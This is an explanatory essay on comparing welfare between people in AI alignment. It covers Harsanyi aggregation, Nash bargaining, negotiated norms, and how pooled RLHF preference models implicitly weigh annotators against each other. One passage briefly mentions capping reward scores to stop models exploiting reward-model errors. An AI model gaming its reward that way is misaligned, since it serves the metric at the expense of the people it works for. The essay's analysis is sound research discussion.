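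Comparable levels also allow some less attractive rules, such as making the best-off person as well off as possible. To get maximin, economists add the condition that people who are worse off count for at least as much as people who are better off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of resources such as roads and power grids, also requires that small errors in the numbers never change a strict ranking. This excludes leximin, because under leximin the smallest difference for the worst-off person overrides any difference for everybody else, so a tiny error can change the ranking.

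If levels and units of welfare are comparable between people, a designer can combine the two concerns. One mixture that Hall and colleagues describe amounts to scoring each option by (1 − *γ*) × (average welfare) + *γ* × (lowest welfare), where *γ* is between 0 and 1. In the second version of the room case, X scores 1 − *γ* and Y scores 0.8 − 0.2*γ*, so Ann gets the room if *γ* is below 1/4 and Ben gets it if *γ* is above 1/4. The designer can't determine which value of *γ* to use by measuring welfare further.

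Even this much information leaves out things people care about. Roberts considers two people for whom welfare levels of 10 and 10 are exactly as good overall as 8 and 14. Since we may shift and stretch everyone's numbers together, 10 and 10 must also be as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. A designer therefore can't make a system tolerate small inequalities but resist large ones. The system also can't treat a group of destitute people differently from a group of rich people if the gaps between people are the same. Both would require a fixed point on the scale, such as a level below which a life is bad.

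Comparable units also require more than knowing the order of people's gains and losses. If we know only that Ann would gain more from a change than either Ben or Cara would lose, we can't tell whether her gain exceeds their combined loss. Roberts proves that if a rule must rank each pair of options using only the order of the gains and losses between them, the only rule that meets the other conditions without a dictator gives equal weight to two people and none to anybody else. To add up gains and losses across a larger group, we need their relative sizes, which we can find only by comparing them with differences involving other options.

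Designers can easily assume comparable units without noticing. Conitzer and colleagues discuss a system in which people rate responses from 0 to 10 and a developer averages the ratings. The average measures total welfare only if a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much to one person as to another. People can also exaggerate. If one person thinks a response deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6, the average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median prevents this, since it stays at 6, but it doesn't measure total welfare. Hall and colleagues want engineers to write the comparisons they rely on into the design specification, where others can challenge them.

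### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Four years after Arrow's theorem, John Harsanyi published a result that seemed to lead to adding up utilities without any comparison at all. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem (1955) has three premises. The first is that each person's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. The second is that the preferences we use to judge for the whole group meet them too. The third is a version of the Pareto condition: if everybody finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

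*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *wₙUₙ*,

give or take a constant, and that no weight has to be negative.

In Harsanyi's argument, if everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too, so the group's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. For each person, and for the group, the utility of a coin toss is halfway between the utilities of its two prizes. The group's utility must therefore change linearly with individual utilities, and only a weighted sum does this. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because Harsanyi assumes people have consistent preferences about risk and does not require Arrow's independence condition.

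The theorem does not determine the weights. An assistant can satisfy all three premises whether it weights Ann and Ben equally and gives her the room, or gives Ben double weight and gives the room to him. Even equal weights have no meaning until we fix the units for each person.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, show what this means for policy. Two groups of equal size have to choose between *a* and *b*, and everyone's utility for *b* is 0. In the first group, 90 per cent have utility 1 for *a* and the rest have −1. In the second, 30 per cent have 1 and the rest have −1. The two groups' average utilities for *a* add up to 0.4, so *a* beats *b*. If the second group cares three times as much, the total is −0.4 and *b* wins, even though everyone would make the same choices in both cases. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey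 instead average how often people choose each option, so the two groups together choose *a* 60 per cent of the time. This avoids comparing how much people care, but someone still has to decide how much each group counts.

Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark developed it in 1991. Even with the right weights, following the theorem means adding up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare, and the two totals may rank plans differently. Suppose we had a true measure of welfare, and that Ann and Ben are both so cautious that their utility is the square root of their welfare. Under one plan, Ann's welfare would be 100 and Ben's 0. Under another, they would have 36 each. Total welfare is higher under the first plan (100 against 72), but total utility is higher under the second (12 against 10). A group that follows the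 theorem with equal weights therefore picks the second plan and doesn't maximise total welfare. Sen and Weymark concluded that Harsanyi had shown how to represent the group's preferences as a sum, but not that the group should be utilitarian.

Harsanyi replied that people's choices under risk reveal how much things matter to them. Someone who accepts a large risk of losing the bar for a small chance of getting the Snickers must want the Snickers very badly. He had already written in 1953 of a "close affinity" between the cardinal utility of welfare economics and that of risky choice. The philosopher John Broome later gave a stronger version of the reply, arguing that we have no clear independent idea of what makes one improvement in a life exactly twice as large as another, so the scale we get from judgements about risk may be the best account of what we mean. On this view, there is no further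 fact that Ann's welfare is 100 when her utility is 10.

How convincing this reply is depends on what welfare is. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, we have little besides choices to measure it with, and the reply is strong. If it is pleasure, a cautious person and a bold one could enjoy the same evening equally and still accept different gambles for it, so Sen and Weymark's objection stands. Even if the reply succeeds, it only lets us compare differences within Ann's life, not Ann's gains with Ben's, so it doesn't settle the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, using an impartial judge who imagines having the same chance of being anyone, but that judge has to compare whole lives.

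### An assistant with two masters

AI researchers have applied Harsanyi's theorem with an AI system in place of the group. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual technical argument for having a system that serves many people maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If the system's own preferences are consistent and it never goes against a unanimous preference, then apparently it must be maximising some such sum.

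Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that this is true only if the people it serves, called principals, have the same beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob 90 per cent sure it will be green.

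Alice and Bob could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which would give each of them 20. But they would both prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Critch and Russell prove that no robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can give both of them 27. If the weights are roughly equal, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If they are far enough apart, the robot gives the cake to the same person whatever its colour.

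The robot needs weights that change with what it observes. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, as each principal judges it. Critch and Russell's main theorem is that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if each principal's weight changes in proportion to the probability that the principal gave to what the robot then saw. Suppose the robot starts with weights of 1/2 each and sees a red cake, to which Alice had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Alice's weight becomes 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets it all, as if she had won a bet with Bob about what the robot would see.

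We can tell that Alice and Bob both prefer the bet without comparing their welfare. But the bet gives the cake to whoever guesses the colour correctly, regardless of who is hungrier or would enjoy it more. Whatever the colour turns out to be, one of them ends up with 30 and the other with 0, whereas halving the cake would have given them 20 each. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because they agree on the policy only because they disagree about the facts. Someone who cares about how well people's lives actually go has a reason to prefer the equal split, even though Alice and Bob would both vote against it beforehand.

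The loser may also regret the arrangement, and Critch and Russell note that it depends on the principals' willingness to honour it after the bets are settled. They hope the arrangement will make joint ownership more attractive to rivals, such as two countries that might otherwise race to build separate AI systems. But the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so two countries that accept it could still disagree about whether to begin at 50:50 or 80:20.

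### Pareto improvements and Nash bargaining

A designer who finds weights hard to justify might prefer a method without them. The most cautious such method allows only Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit somebody and harm nobody. It needs no comparison between people, because the assistant only has to check whether each person gains or loses by their own standards. If we know nothing about how people's units relate, Pareto judgements are the only ones that hold under every permitted rescaling of those units.

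This method can't settle who gets the quiet room, because either choice leaves one person worse off than the other choice would. It also favours whatever arrangement is already in place. Suppose Ben has a standing booking for every morning. Moving him out for Ann's interview would harm him, so an assistant that makes only Pareto improvements would let him stay and read his newspaper. If Ann had the standing booking, the same assistant would never move her. Anyone who defends the result as fair has to defend the original booking, which is hard to do without considering what each of them loses by it.

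In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way of choosing among agreements that would make both parties better off. His solution starts from a fallback point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. It then picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback:

(*U*_Ann(*x*) − *U*_Ann(fallback)) × (*U*_Ben(*x*) − *U*_Ben(fallback)).

If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by 2 and add 5, the 5 cancels when we subtract his fallback, and his gain doubles for every outcome. Every product therefore doubles, and the same outcome still has the largest product. Nash's solution thus passes the test that the sum fails when units aren't comparable. Sen's 1970 result doesn't apply to it because it relaxes independence, letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on the fallback as well.

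Suppose the assistant can draw lots for the room with any odds, and that the room stays empty if Ann and Ben don't agree. If Ann's chance of getting it is *p*, her expected utility is *p* and Ben's is 0.6(1 − *p*). Their product, 0.6*p*(1 − *p*), is largest when *p* is 1/2. Doubling Ben's numbers changes the 0.6 to 1.2 but leaves the best *p* the same, as does multiplying Ann's by 100. Nash's solution here is therefore a coin toss, whether or not there is an interview. If there were a third option, such as sharing the room, the solution would also depend on how close sharing came to having the room alone for each of them, but still not on how much the room matters to Ann compared with Ben.

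A coin toss is also among the best options for an assistant that maximises a sum, but only if the assistant multiplies Ben's numbers by exactly 5/3, which makes his gain equal Ann's. If we doubled Ben's numbers, the factor would have to be 5/6. So Nash's solution implies a rate of exchange between Ann's utility and Ben's, but that rate comes from the available options, not from how much each of them benefits.

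Changing the fallback changes the outcome. Suppose Ben's desk is beside the room, so that without an agreement he would get there first half the time and a visitor would take the room the other half. Ben's fallback is now 0.3 and Ann's is still 0. The product becomes *p* × (0.6(1 − *p*) − 0.3), which is largest when *p* is 1/4, so Ben's better fallback halves Ann's chance of getting the room.

When Nash's solution is used to predict what two people will agree to, the fallback is what would actually happen if they failed to agree. A designer who uses it to decide what people should get has to justify the fallback. If the justification is property or prior rights, no comparison of welfare is needed, though people can still ask whether those rights are fair. Choosing a fallback because it leaves everybody equally badly off does require comparing their levels of welfare.

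Hall and colleagues describe a case with a fairly natural fallback. Several households with solar panels share a power line that can't carry everything they generate, and the grid operator has to decide whose output to cut. Each lost unit of power costs some households more than others, but the operator doesn't know by how much. It would have to find out to minimise the total cost. If the fallback is to cut everyone off, the operator can instead maximise the product of the amounts of power it accepts from each household, and the unknown costs cancel. The operator could also apply an exponent to each household's gain, for example to reflect how many people live there. These exponents work much like Harsanyi's weights. In the first version of the room case, an exponent of 2 for Ann would raise her chance from 1/2 to 2/3.

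### Negotiated norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregated preferences as the target for AI systems. They think it unlikely that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, and they doubt that any developer has an incentive to build a system that serves everyone impartially. Even a willing developer would face the problem that defeated central planners, because finding the best outcome for millions of people takes far more information and computation than anyone has. They also point out that the judgements developers collect are often not about welfare. For example, an annotator who marks a response as harmful is applying a standard rather than reporting a personal gain or loss.

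Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected by a system negotiate norms for it, which would vary with its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others. They expect people to agree on such norms more easily than on how to weigh everybody's preferences.

In Ann and Ben's office, the staff might agree that job interviews take priority over reading. The assistant could apply that norm without estimating whether Ben's factor is above 5/3. If the staff adopted the norm because they thought interviews matter more to people, they made the comparison themselves, once, for a whole class of cases. This still has advantages over leaving the comparison to the assistant, because the staff can discuss the norm openly and change it later. But they may not have needed to compare different people's interests.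 If everybody expects to have an interview some day, each of them can accept the norm by weighing their own future interviews against their own mornings with the newspaper. This works less well if Ben is about to retire and will never have another interview, because then he only loses from the norm. The others would need another reason why he should accept it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some comparisons. They agree that one person's wish to avoid severe illness should count for more than another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask, but they want a moral justification for such weightings, which they think utility theory can't supply. Some of the methods they suggest also rely on comparisons. For example, they say that when people disagree about what is harmful, developers might rely on annotators from the groups most directly affected, or even give all the weight to whoever objects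 most strongly. The second option requires developers to compare how strongly different people object, a unit comparison that choice data can't provide.

They describe two ways of judging whether an agreement is fair. The first is to check whether everybody gains relative to a fair starting position, which brings back the problem of choosing a fallback. The second, which they prefer, comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and requires a norm to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether Ben can reasonably reject the interview norm depends at least partly on how the burden it puts on him compares with the burden on Ann without it. This is still a comparison between two people, although it can be rough and can appeal to things like missing a job opportunity without putting a number on anybody's welfare.

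If the negotiators can't agree and a system has little effect on outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each party run its own. Conitzer and colleagues similarly compare diverse users to a group of friends who split up and go to different restaurants. But giving Ann and Ben separate assistants would still leave them with only one quiet room. For some harder cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Whoever works out the hypothetical agreement has to assume what each side would concede, and these assumptions can favour one side as much as a choice of weights would.

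A real negotiation also needs a list of participants. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consult everybody a system affects, but this is rarely feasible, so they discuss random samples, citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, with delegates for small children and animals. They leave open whether everyone's input should count equally or whether more experienced evaluators should count for more. Organisers who invite only people with a serious stake have to judge whose stake is serious. Giving one vote to everybody affected means that someone who could lose a job to the system has the same say as someone who might wait a minute longer for a reply.

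## Does training on pooled human feedback already compare people?

Developers who train an assistant with RLHF usually pool many annotators' choices in one reward model without deciding how much one annotator's gain counts against another's. The Bradley-Terry formula weighs those gains against each other anyway, because it treats the consistency of a person's choices as a measure of how much they care.

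Suppose Ann and Ben's assistant also writes the office newsletter and shows each of them many pairs of drafts, one short and one long. Ann picks the short draft 73 per cent of the time, and Ben picks the long one 88 per cent of the time. If the assistant assumes that both have a choice precision of 1, it concludes that the utility difference between the drafts is twice as large for Ben as for Ann, and it writes long newsletters. But if Ben's precision were really 4, his utility difference would be half of Ann's, and an assistant that adds up utilities should keep the newsletter short.

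A person's choices determine only their utility divided by the noise in their choices. The implicit unit of utility in RLHF is therefore the difference in utility that moves a person from choosing between two options at random to picking one of them 73 per cent of the time. Giving everybody the same precision assumes that this difference is worth the same to everybody, which is a unit comparison. There may be good reasons to use this unit, but developers can use the formula without giving any.

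Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula assumes each response has one true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences in bias follow the same bell-shaped distribution for everyone. They note that the scale of this noise can be absorbed into the utilities. That is harmless for one person, but if Ann and Ben differ in noise, absorbing it multiplies their utilities by different factors.

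Many things that affect consistency have little to do with how much a person cares. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators' judgements vary with factors such as fatigue, expertise and interface design. If Ann chooses more erratically because she is labelling drafts at the end of a long shift, her preferences look weaker and count for less. An expert who always spots the better answer counts for more, even if the answer makes no difference to their own life.

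The problem arises even with a single user. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to different qualities of a text. The choices fix the weights only relative to the noise, so the paper requires the weights to sum to 1. It then builds a separate model for each user, which avoids weighing users against each other. With 100 choices from each simulated user, the users preferred their own model to an equal-weight one in 64 to 92 per cent of decided comparisons, depending on the task. Separate models work well for a summary that only one person will read, but Ann and Ben get the same newsletter, so their preferences still have to be weighed against each other.

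### Sixty mild preferences against forty strong ones

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer response A to response B by 0.1, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 1. If these numbers are all on one scale, B has the higher average utility, because 0.4 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 0.1. When a developer pools the comparisons and fits a single reward model, A gets the higher score if it wins more than half of them. At a precision of 2, the majority pick A 55 per cent of the time and the minority pick it 12 per cent of the time. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 38 per cent, of the comparisons, and B gets the higher score. The table shows the results at other levels of precision.

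| Choice precision | Majority's chance of picking A | Minority's chance of picking A | A's share of all comparisons | Response with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.5% | 45% | 48% | B |
| 2 | 55% | 12% | 38% | B |
| 20 | 88% | almost 0 | 53% | A |
| No noise | 100% | 0 | 60% | A |

A person's influence on the pooled result is limited by how far their chance of picking A is from one half. When precision rises from 2 to 20, the majority go from 5 percentage points above one half to 38 above, an almost eightfold increase in influence. The minority go from 38 points below to 50 below, which is the maximum and an increase of less than a third. The winner changes at a precision of about 16, and with no noise the reward model favors whichever option most people prefer. More careful annotators can therefore make the result worse by the standard of average utility.

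The result at a precision of 2 looks better, since B wins, but it depends on everyone having that precision. Suppose instead that the minority prefer B by only 0.1 and choose ten times as precisely as the majority. A still wins 38 per cent of the comparisons, but now has the higher average utility. The pooled figure would also be 38 per cent if there were no disagreement and every annotator preferred B by 0.25 with a precision of 2. A developer who sees only the pooled comparisons can't distinguish these three populations.

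### RLHF and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more than two responses, the reward model ranks them by a version of the Borda count. This version scores each response by its average chance of winning a comparison with another response, rather than by adding up points for places on a ballot as the election rule does.

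When developers fit the scores as closely as possible to the data, the formula predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had. A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so if all responses face the same mix of rivals, the one with more wins must have the higher score. This holds whether the wins come from a few people who care a great deal or from many who hardly care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college. We judge this result to be bad by comparing what is at stake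 for the two groups, using what we know about money and education. The reward model lacks that information because the developers didn't include who made each choice in its training data.

The Borda count can also change when nobody's preferences do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. The first group's utilities for three responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, at 5. If the third response makes up 2 per cent of the responses in the training data, and the other two are equally common, the second response also has the highest Borda count. If the third response makes up 4 per cent, the first response has the highest count instead. When all three are equally common, halving everyone's precision also reverses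 the order of the first two.

In another of their examples, pooling favours a compromise that nobody values highly. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The rest value medium at 1 and the other two at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 4/3, against 1 for medium. But medium wins just over half of its comparisons with each of them, so RLHF trains the assistant to write medium summaries.

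Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. If developers know which comparisons came from the same person, they can use two from each annotator to estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. This doesn't settle the choice of unit, because the paper applies the same Bradley-Terry formula to every group. If one group chose more carefully than the others, its members would appear to have more at stake, even if developers knew who made each comparison.

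### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far a trained model can fall short of the best average utility. In their set-up, every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and all users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same precision, β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. If a method has a distortion of 3, some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had.

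Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 4.6, so that a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1 per cent of the time. About 2.3 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The rest get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other response. Every response then wins half of its comparisons with every other, so if each user makes only one comparison, the data don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average utility is about 0.023, and the others' is about 0.01. If there are many responses, choosing at random will nearly always miss A.

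In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when each user makes one comparison. This is about 2.34 at a β of 4.6, and roughly β/2 when β is large. If training can move the model to whatever response scores highest, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 5.5 in the example. For large β it is at least about β, twice the minimum.

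RLHF can do far worse when developers penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, as they normally do. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone gets 1 from response C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B. Two users in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from A or C. If almost every comparison involves C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000, mostly because of the two users who prefer it, and A does so about 2.2 times, mostly by mistake. B therefore scores higher than A. C scores much higher than both, but if the original model almost never produced C, the penalty stops the model from learning to produce it. The model then learns to produce B rather than A, although B has one five-hundredth of A's average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in cases like this can grow exponentially with β.

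They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It treats training as a game between two models, where the goal is to produce the response that people are more likely to prefer. In equilibrium, each model uses a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. For the three friends whose majorities for Indian, Thai and pizza went in a circle, the rule picks each dish a third of the time, because each dish beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one.

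Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from single comparisons, however developers sample the pairs and however they limit how far the model can move. But this guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't recover lost information about intensity. With only two responses and no such limit, Nash learning picks whichever wins more comparisons, just as RLHF does. In the example with sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones, it would also pick A at a precision of 20.

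*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, finds that RLHF does much better if its scores are capped. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes capping or rescaling scores as an already common way to stop models from exploiting errors in the reward model. Oko and colleagues show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those that the original model tends to produce. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × *B*, where *B* is a limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. If annotators saw some response up to a hundred times as often as the model produces it, *B* is about 4.6. If there is no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

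This is reassuring about standard practice, because Sun and colleagues describe the usual data as pairs of responses sampled from the model that developers want to train. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's responses have more reason to worry.

Both papers measure the loss on a scale that we can't confirm from people's choices. In the example with β at 4.6, suppose we multiply the utilities of the 97.7 per cent by 100 and divide their precision by 100. They would make the same choices as before, but every response except A would now have an average utility of about 0.98, so a method would be correct not to choose A. The ratio also depends on where we set zero. If we added 0.5 to everyone's utilities, no choice would change, but A's advantage would shrink from 2.3 times to less than 1.03 times. The bounds don't justify a common scale, though they are useful for comparing training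 methods once we accept one.

### A randomly chosen annotator

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, on average, RLHF affects each person's welfare in the same way as a much simpler system that answers each question by picking an annotator at random and copying a choice that annotator would make. Their proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the options, that users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators answered, and that the trained system chooses with some randomness. Because of this randomness, the system in the two-response example would give A 53 per cent of the time at a precision of 20, whereas a system that always picked the highest score would always give A.

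If annotators make no mistakes and each is equally likely to label any question, this becomes a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides. Nobody can gain from lying under this rule. If the lottery picks Ben, he wants the system to know his true preference, and if it doesn't, his answer makes no difference. But the rule ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, and its worst-case loss of average utility has no limit. It does badly when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

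When annotators do make mistakes, they can gain influence by lying. Someone who would honestly pick B 88 per cent of the time can pick it every time, and the formula treats the extra consistency as a stronger preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every annotator with some influence can gain by exaggerating, and that a larger exaggeration always works better than a smaller one. Someone who wants a large say in how an assistant behaves should therefore always pick the response they prefer, even when they find the two almost equally good.

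The researchers also calculated how much less total utility a random dictatorship would produce on real choices than a system that maximises the sum of the fitted utilities. The food distribution data come from only 19 people, who made 45 choices each.

| What people chose between | What they mostly disagreed about | Total utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | How strongly they preferred things | 15.7% |
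| Language-model responses | Which things they preferred | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | How strongly they preferred things | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | Which things they preferred | 41.8% |

The losses were smaller where people tended to form larger majorities. They are moderate for a rule that can do arbitrarily badly in theory, but all four percentages depend on comparing the size of one person's fitted utilities with another's. So does any claim about mean welfare or about how unequally a system spreads its benefits. If we doubled the fitted utilities of half the participants, the best system for the group and the losses could change. The findings about who does worse than under a random choice and who can gain by exaggerating would not change.

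The fitting procedure also penalises large utilities to keep the estimates stable, and this penalty has a larger effect when there is less data. If two people have the same preferences and are equally consistent, the one who answered 20 questions will tend to get smaller utilities than the one who answered 400, and so count for less in the sum.

Asking participants the same question twice helps only a little, because someone who changes their answer may be careless or may find the two patients almost equally deserving. In the kidney data, 23 per cent of comparisons repeated one the participant had already seen, and participants changed their answers on 6.9 per cent of the repeats.

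Some of the welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose don't need a common unit of utility. For example, a designer can require that nobody loses more than 5 per cent of the most they could have gained, a limit that depends only on each person's own utilities. A floor that allows everybody the same numerical loss does need a common unit, because doubling someone's utilities would double their measured loss and could push them past the limit. Whichever floor the designer chooses, the system ends up maximising a weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight. The designer therefore sets some of the exchange rates between people indirectly, by choosing how much protection to give.

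### Modelling the noise, or ignoring it

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that standard RLHF gives too little weight to decisive people if the aim is to maximise average utility. Under certain assumptions about the data, the fitted utilities are a weighted average of individual utilities, and each person's weight depends on the variance of their choices. This variance is 0.25 for someone who picks at random, about 0.11 for someone who picks one option 88 per cent of the time, and 0.01 for someone who picks it 99 per cent of the time. A decisive person still has more influence than an erratic one with the same tastes, but less than in proportion to the larger utilities that the formula assigns them.

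The proposed alternative, the sign estimator, ignores how large each majority is. It chooses scores that put the more popular response first in as many comparisons as possible. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that strong preferences on one side balance strong preferences on the other. In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, its scores differed from the population's average preference in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for standard RLHF.

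The example with sixty mild and forty strong preferences isn't symmetric, and at a precision of 20 the sign estimator also picks A. Whether a population is symmetric also depends on the units of utility. If we doubled the utilities of everyone on one side and halved their precision, the model would fit their choices equally well, but the population would no longer be symmetric. The estimator therefore still compares people, but it assumes that the intensities of their preferences balance instead of estimating how they compare.

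Another approach lets noise differ between annotators. In Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, the precision of an annotator's answers depends on information about the annotator, which could include age. The model can then give less weight to someone who often makes mistakes. Separating precision from reward requires fixing part of the formula for precision in advance.

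This model also assumes that all annotators share a single reward. If 60 per cent of people prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, it can account for a group that consistently chooses the lower-reward response only by giving its members a negative precision, which the paper interprets as a lack of expertise or even hostile intent. That may be right for a factual question, such as who the president of South Africa is, but not if some people just like shorter summaries. Standard RLHF on individual data treats differences in consistency as differences in how much people care, while this model treats them as differences in reliability. When people agree on which response is better, their choices fit either interpretation.

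MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to protect minorities more directly. It sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each group and trains the assistant to make the lowest group reward as high as possible. This requires comparing welfare levels between groups, but the Bradley-Terry formula only determines differences in reward within each group.

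The result therefore depends on where each group's zero is set, as it did for maximin in the quiet room case. If one group prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 0.6, and each group's less preferred response scores 0, the lowest score is 0 under both responses, so they tie. If each group's scores average 0 instead, the lowest score is −0.3 under A and −0.5 under B, so A wins.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a rule for combining rewards must rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices, it has to be a weighted sum, up to a constant. Maximising the lowest reward or the product of the rewards doesn't meet this requirement. The sum meets it only because the shared formula has already fixed the unit of each person's reward.

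A defender of MaxMin-RLHF could measure each group's gain over some baseline, such as the assistant's behaviour before training. The method would then help whichever group gains least, which isn't always the worst-off group. In the Pell Grant example, it would start by treating rich and poor applicants as equally well off. A developer who wanted to give priority to the poor applicants would have to use information about their lives that their choices between chatbot responses don't contain.

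### Pooled feedback in 2026

Pooled preference data still matters in 2026, though it is hard to say how much. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article, calls RLHF the foundational technique of current alignment and says that all the leading laboratories use it, but the company statements it quotes in support are about earlier systems, such as Google's Bard chatbot from 2023. The article also discusses alternatives such as Constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges responses by written principles, replacing some of the human comparisons. Researchers still treat the pooled model as standard. For example, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) starts with a formula that assumes every annotator has the same preference between any two responses, then tries to relax that assumption.

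Pooled choices also affect which models look best. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits Bradley-Terry scores to their votes. Sun and colleagues report that by 2024 it had ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. Gölz and colleagues point out that their results apply here too, so the top model may have a much lower average utility than another model. The ranking can also depend on which models the site pairs most often, and the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more than others.

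Developers can reduce disagreement by giving annotators detailed rules, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends when helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. Agreement among annotators then mostly reflects how clear the rules are. If a developer pools these labels with ordinary preferences, a clear rule about formatting can produce larger score differences than a vague rule about serious harm.

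## Can a common unit of utility be constructed?

RLHF's unit of utility follows from its formula, but economists have also proposed units deliberately and argued for them. Some economists count the smallest differences a person can notice, some give everyone a scale of the same length, and some measure everyone's gains against a single good. If one of these units were right, Ann and Ben's assistant could work out its missing factor from their preferences.

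### Counting noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person detects reliably, which in psychology experiments usually means 75 per cent of the time. In 1879 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using it to measure pleasure, writing in *The Hedonical Calculus* that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Total happiness would then depend on how many people feel pleasure, for how long, and how many perceptible steps above zero their pleasure is.

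Later versions of the idea replace pleasure with preference. In 1956 Duncan Luce pointed out that nobody can taste the difference a single grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee. If indifference were transitive, as economics textbooks assume, someone who can't tell *n* grains from *n* + 1 would be indifferent between any two amounts of sugar. Luce therefore gave each person a threshold, δ, as well as a utility function. The person prefers *x* to *y* only if *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) is greater than δ.

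We can use each person's threshold as the unit. Suppose, as before, that the quiet room is worth 1 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben. If Ann's threshold is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.2, the room is worth 10 noticeable steps to Ann and 3 to Ben. Doubling Ben's numbers also doubles his threshold, so the room is still worth 3 steps to him.

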